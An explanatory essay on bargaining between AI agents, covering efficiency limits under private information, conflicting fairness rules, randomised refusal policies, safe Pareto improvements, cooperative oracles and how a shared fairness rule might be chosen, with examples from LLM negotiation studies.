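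Without a subsidy, even the best possible rules let the buyer and seller trade only when v exceeds c by at least $25, and capture 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gains. Erdogan and colleagues told their bargaining agents that values and costs were spread evenly between $20 and $100. If the agents know nothing more, the threshold is $20, so even ideal bargainers would miss many trades with smaller gains.

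Sajja and colleagues make the same point about their own benchmark, a frontier they computed for negotiators who reveal everything. In any study that hides preferences and then measures distance from the full-information frontier, even ideal bargainers might fall short of that frontier.

But private information can't explain all the failures, because nothing relevant was hidden in Ali's games or in the auctions with exact values. Li and colleagues told some agents to describe their priorities truthfully and allowed others to mislead, and the loss of joint value was nearly the same, at 19.5% and 21.6%.

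The theorem also requires uncertainty about whether trade is worthwhile. If everyone knows that the seller's cost is at most $40 and the buyer's value is at least $60, they can always trade at a fixed price of $50. In Liang and Xu's supply problem, the buyer's demand was private, but trade was worthwhile whatever that demand was. Ideal bargainers would capture essentially all of the gain, or 96.4% after subtracting the cost of delay. The language models captured 95.4% before that cost and 66.2% after it, because they took about three rounds to agree instead of one or two. Software can complete a round in seconds, so the 66.2% figure matters only if delay is as costly as the problem assumes.

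### One agent for everyone

A shared agent might find joint gains that separate agents miss. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated people who had to share things like a computing budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each person had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone.

A mediator can also step in after the bargaining. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had pairs of people negotiate a deal, then had a language model interview each side in confidence and propose a revision. The original deal stood unless both sides accepted the revision. Both accepted in 87% of pairs, so most of the original deals were probably not Pareto optimal. The revised deals may not have been Pareto optimal either, since acceptance doesn't rule out a still better deal.

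Such an agent is limited by how well it knows the people it serves. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees brought in books to give away, and Claude agents traded the books for them after a short chat about what each person liked to read. Given two books, the agent correctly predicted which one its user would prefer 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic attributes the market's shortfall mostly to this lack of information rather than to how the agents traded. Even when no agent would change the allocation, two people may therefore still prefer each other's books.

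## What happens when agents disagree about what is fair?

When two firms divided a day of computing time, agent 1's utility from a share s was 2s and agent 2's was √(1−s). Suppose agent 1's developer considers the Nash rule fair, so agent 1 demands 0.667 of the day. Agent 2's developer prefers the egalitarian rule, so agent 2 demands 0.610. The program allots the time only if the demands total at most one day. They add up to 1.277, so neither firm gets anything, although each agent asked only for its share of a Pareto optimal agreement.

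Here each agent favours the rule that gives it more. If they swapped rules, agent 1 would ask for only 0.390 and agent 2 for 0.333. Their demands would not conflict, but more than a quarter of the day would go unused.

### Agents trained apart

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) argued that such failures are likely when companies train their agents separately and deploy them without first agreeing on a rule.

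Whether fairness rules conflict depends on the bargaining problem. Suppose two friends want to attend a concert together, and going to different concerts is worth 0 to both. If Bach is worth 3 to the first friend and 2 to the second, written (3, 2), and Stravinsky is worth (2, 3), the problem is symmetric and every impartial rule allows a fair coin toss between the concerts. But if Bach is worth (4, 1) and Stravinsky (2, 2), the utilitarian rule selects Bach, the egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky, and the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules select a fair coin toss, with an expected value of (3, 1.5).

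Impartiality still rules out some demands. If the options were worth (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial rule would select the second, so an agent that insisted on it could not appeal to any principle.

To test the argument, Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents to play repeated games, then matched agents from different training runs. Two of the games had a single obvious way to cooperate. The other two were the asymmetric concert game and a coin-collecting game on a grid, in which full cooperation benefited one player more. Some agents had an explicit standard, either the sum of the payoffs or a measure that penalised inequality, and punished partners that seemed to cheat. Others had no explicit standard but took their partner's learning into account.

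Agents from different runs usually cooperated in the first two games. In the other two, those that shared a standard did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different standards did much worse. The scoring was lenient, since it gave full marks to any outcome that was best under at least one of the standards. In the coin game, some agents punished partners for following a different impartial standard, as though those partners were cheating.

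The researchers then gave each agent a list of acceptable standards. An agent that noticed its partner following a different standard picked again at random from its own list, and it punished only behavior that still looked like cheating. With this change, agents in the concert game failed to coordinate only when their lists had no standard in common.

But an agent that accepts either standard can be exploited, because it will end up following the inequality-averse one whenever its partner accepts nothing else. Each developer therefore has a reason to build an agent that accepts only one standard, and two such agents with different standards fail as before. The experiments also assumed that the agents knew each other's payoffs. When payoffs are private, it is harder to tell a partner with a different standard from one that is cheating.

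### Refusing some of the time

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes that an agent accept a deal it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair deal. This lets the agent be flexible without rewarding stubbornness. Suppose an agent thinks payoffs of (12, 12) are fair, with its own payoff listed first, and failing to agree gives (8, 8). It should refuse (9, 14), because otherwise anyone who could predict its behaviour would offer it nothing better. But it can accept (10, 11), since its partner would have done better by agreeing to (12, 12).

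Often there is no deal like (10, 11) on the table. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, gets the same effect by randomising. In this game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If it refuses everything below $5, it gets nothing from a proposer who sincerely believes that $4.99 is fair. If it accepts everything, it invites low offers. Yudkowsky's responder instead accepts an offer of q dollars, when q is below 5, with probability

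(5/(10 − q))^1.01.

The responder accepts $4 about 83% of the time. The proposer would keep $6, so on average it gets slightly less than the $5 it would get by offering an equal split. The exponent is just above 1 so that an unfair offer always loses the proposer a little money on average.

Suppose agent 1 demands 0.667 of the computing time and agent 2 thinks agent 1 deserves 0.390. Agent 2 should accept with a probability slightly below 0.390/0.667, which is about 58% with Yudkowsky's exponent. Agent 1 then expects 0.388 of the computing time, so it gains nothing by demanding more than 0.390, but about 42% of such talks fail.

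If agent 2 makes the demand, agent 1 has to compare utilities rather than shares, because agent 2 doesn't value time in proportion to the amount. A share of 0.610 is worth 0.781 to agent 2, and the 0.333 that agent 1 considers fair is worth 0.577. Agent 1 should therefore accept with a probability just under 74%. To calculate this, agent 1 must know agent 2's utility function.

Under this policy, when agent 1 demands 0.667, the expected utility of agent 2, the responder, is about 0.34, but accepting for certain would give it 0.577. Agent 2 would therefore gain by giving in once the demand has arrived. The policy deters unfair demands only if agent 1 can predict that agent 2 will refuse. Yudkowsky assumes that the agents know each other's algorithms, and concedes that nobody had derived the policy from a formal theory of rational choice.

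People behave somewhat similarly. In one experiment that Yudkowsky cites, responders offered a share of $10 accepted 96% of $5 offers, 79% of $4 offers and 45% of $3 offers. A proposer would then expect to earn $4.80 from offering $5, $4.74 from offering $4 and $3.15 from offering $3. But participants who scored well on a test of reflective thinking accepted 92% of $4 offers, so offering them $4 earned an average of $5.52, more than the $4.95 from offering $5.

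Such lenient responders can also lead proposers to make lower offers to everyone else. Suppose most agents accept $3 offers 70% of the time, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average. If more than one agent in 14 accepts them 90% of the time, a proposer who can't tell the agents apart does better by offering $3 than $5.

The waste may be hard to avoid. Yudkowsky was responding to a proof by Stuart Armstrong that any bargaining solution that stays on the Pareto frontier can give agents an incentive to lie about their utilities. In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2013 post, Armstrong suggested a less wasteful alternative: giving each agent the amount that the other considers fair for it. Agent 1 would get 0.390 of the day and agent 2 would get 0.333, with 0.277 left unused. Both agents prefer this to agent 1 demanding 0.667 and agent 2 refusing 42% of the time.

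The weakness of this scheme is that an agent's own payoff doesn't depend on what it considers fair for the other. A spiteful agent could declare that the other deserves nothing without reducing its own payoff, which it couldn't do under Yudkowsky's policy.

### Making failure less costly

Another approach keeps the agents' demands the same but changes what happens when those demands conflict. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how the agents bargain that never makes any of them worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained, and sometimes makes at least one better off.

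*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with an example in which two countries both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to send troops and claim it. If both claim it, they go to war and each gets −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

The countries could instead tell their representatives to send no troops, but to bargain as though two competing claims were still worth −3. The representatives then face a game with the same structure, so Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that they should make the same claims as before. But when the claims clash, each country now gets a peaceful outcome worth 1. Neither country has to estimate how likely war was. Each must make its instruction conditional on the other's, because a country that sent troops against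 an unarmed rival would take the desert.

This method can improve only outcomes that are bad for everyone. Suppose the representatives would otherwise reach (4, 0) half the time and (0, 4) the other half, and (3, 3) is also available. Each country's expected payoff is 2, so both would gain on average by switching to (3, 3). But the switch isn't safe, because whichever country would have received 4 gets only 3.

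DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, applied the idea to programs that can read each other's code. A *renegotiation program* contains an ordinary bargaining program, called its default, and follows these steps:

1. Read the other agent's program. If it isn't a renegotiation program, play the default against it.
2. If it is, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
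3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that result, carry it out. Otherwise, play the default.

Suppose two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting for their users. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first user and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and no meeting is worth 0 to each. If each assistant insists on its own user's favourite slot, there is no meeting. If both are instructed to switch to slot 3 when they clash in this way, each user gets 1.

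The assistants still have to propose the same improvement, so the original dispute can recur. After a clash over the computing time, for example, agent 1 might propose taking 0.6 of the day while agent 2 proposes giving agent 1 0.45. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a *set* of improvements it would accept, and this set can depend on the other agent's program. If the sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an improvement from the overlap that no other improvement in it dominates.

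They proved that, under certain assumptions, no agent has a reason to avoid a program of this kind that guarantees it at least the payoff it would get from the Pareto optimal agreement that is worst for it. If all the agents use such programs, they all get at least that much. In the scheduling problem, that payoff is 1 for each user.

In the computing problem, the guaranteed payoff is zero. Giving the whole day to one firm is Pareto optimal, so each agent's worst efficient payoff is the same as its payoff from failing to agree. The guarantee becomes valuable when failing to agree is worse than conceding the whole day. If the agents would sabotage each other after a clash, lowering each one's payoff by 0.5, the guarantee would prevent that loss but still wouldn't secure either firm any computing time. DiGiovanni and colleagues also showed that, under their assumptions, no higher payoff is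 guaranteed when interests conflict.

The result requires the programs to read each other's code exactly and to know all the payoffs. Agents must also prefer larger sets of acceptable improvements when they would do equally well either way. Finally, adding options that are better for everyone must not make the selection rule choose an outcome that is worse for someone.

The most doubtful assumption is that no agent will punish another for being willing to renegotiate. If agent 2 knows that agent 1 will always accept a modest fallback, agent 2 risks less by refusing everything except that fallback and its own favourite deals. Agent 1 could then miss out on a better agreement.

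In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2026) warns that agents may demand more if they expect failed bargaining to do less harm, so others may refuse to take part unless they can rule this out. How to rule it out is still an open question. The Center also warns that agents can lock in demands too early. For example, two AI systems might each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either could see that the other had done the same. The Center plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would prevent safe Pareto improvements later. In its informal experience, models mostly reason poorly about the subject.

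Agents may not always need to read each other's code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can verify only after the fact. Deciding whether a safe improvement exists ranges from easy to NP-hard, depending on the type of commitment.

Even when safe improvements work as intended, the agents still have to choose among them, and some favour one side. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that an agent can accept whichever safe improvement the other demands, provided it can't be safely improved any further. In the desert example this would be sensible, because any such improvement removes the war. But accepting the other side's demand lets that side control how the benefits of avoiding war are divided.

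### Outcomes that nobody considers exploitative

*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) developed Yudkowsky's idea into a general procedure. Each agent has a *fair set*, which contains the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. These may include outcomes in which it exploits others. The agents find the outcomes that are in every agent's fair set, then choose one that is Pareto optimal among them. The chosen outcome may not be Pareto optimal among all feasible outcomes.

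In one of Garrabrant's examples, each of two agents can help the other. The helper loses 1 unit of utility and the other gains 2, so if both always help, each gets 1. But each thinks it should have to help only 90% of the time while the other always helps, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each will let the other have at most 0.8, and lowers that limit by a tenth of any shortfall in its own utility below 1.1. The best outcome that both accept gives each about 0.767. Because they disagree, each gets almost a quarter less than under full cooperation, but they still cooperate most of the time.

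The procedure applies to the computing time if each agent controls how much the other's firm receives. Agent 2 thinks each agent should get a utility of 0.781, while agent 1 thinks it should get 1.333 and agent 2 should get 0.577. If each reduces what it allows the other by a tenth of its own shortfall, the best outcome in the overlap gives agent 1 a share of 0.377 and agent 2 a share of 0.270. About 35% of the day goes unused, but the talks never fail. As the reduction shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches Armstrong's.

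Garrabrant proved that the overlap is never empty, provided that each agent has some response it considers fair whatever the others do, and that its fair responses do not jump as the others' behaviour changes. The proof uses Kakutani's theorem, which guarantees that a map of this kind has a fixed point. The conditions exclude the most stubborn agents. For example, an agent that considers nothing fair except getting 0.667 of the day has no fair response when agent 2 allows it only 0.390.

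The procedure may also leave the outcome undetermined. If one agent always helps and considers any such outcome fair, every outcome in the overlap can be Pareto optimal within that overlap. Garrabrant then allows an arbitrary choice among them.

### Who chooses the rule?

These methods limit the damage from disagreement, but they would be unnecessary if both agents accepted the same rule. All four standard rules are impartial, so the agents need a reason other than impartiality to accept one over the others.

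A fairness rule could get its authority from prior consent. Two firms that share a computer could agree on a rule before they know what their agents will have to divide. A firm that later does badly under the rule can't easily complain that someone imposed it. Agreement should be easier when the rule covers more decisions, because it is harder for either firm to predict which rule will favour it.

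The strongest objection is that choosing a rule is itself a bargaining problem. If firm 1 expects its agent usually to be in agent 1's position, it will want the utilitarian rule, which gives it 0.938 of the day, and firm 2 will want the egalitarian one. They would then need a rule for choosing rules. Consent ends this regress only if the firms are uncertain enough about their future positions, or care enough about reaching an agreement to stop arguing.

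The firms could instead let an impartial mediator choose. A mediator can also change the agents' incentives so that they keep to its decision. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) trained an outside planner to reward and punish two learning agents in simple games where they would otherwise usually have learned to betray each other. With the planner, they learned to cooperate. In some games they kept cooperating after Baumann switched the planner off, but in others they cooperated only while it kept intervening.

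A mediator can be unbiased between the parties and still have to choose a rule that one of them rejects. Baumann's planner tried to maximise the sum of the rewards, which is the utilitarian standard. In the asymmetric concert game, a mediator with this aim would always choose Bach, and the friend who gets 1 instead of 2 could reasonably object to using the sum as the standard. Better methods of mediation don't resolve this objection. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, study how someone who controls which game the agents play can identify a better game without predicting how they will play it. A mediator could use the same reasoning to help both agents or to favour one of them.

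Agents can follow an established convention without a prior agreement or a mediator. If everyone expects an equal split, an agent that demands more will usually be refused, and one that demands less gives value away. Yudkowsky thinks fairness may work this way, with agents converging on a point because they expect others to do so. A convention can also be simple. Giving each firm half the day matches none of the four rules, but it is Pareto optimal and requires no knowledge of anyone's utility.

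But a division isn't fair just because everyone expects it. A convention that always gives one group the smaller share may be stable, because any member who asks for more gets nothing. Conventions also differ between groups. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* reports ultimatum experiments with two groups whose attitudes to fairness differed. In one group, Kenyan farmers, almost half refused offers of 30%. Agents that learn their conventions from different groups could disagree just as agents with different formulas do. An asymmetric problem may have no obvious convention, because splitting the hours equally, giving equal gains in utility and giving each agent the same fraction of its maximum all treat the agents equally.
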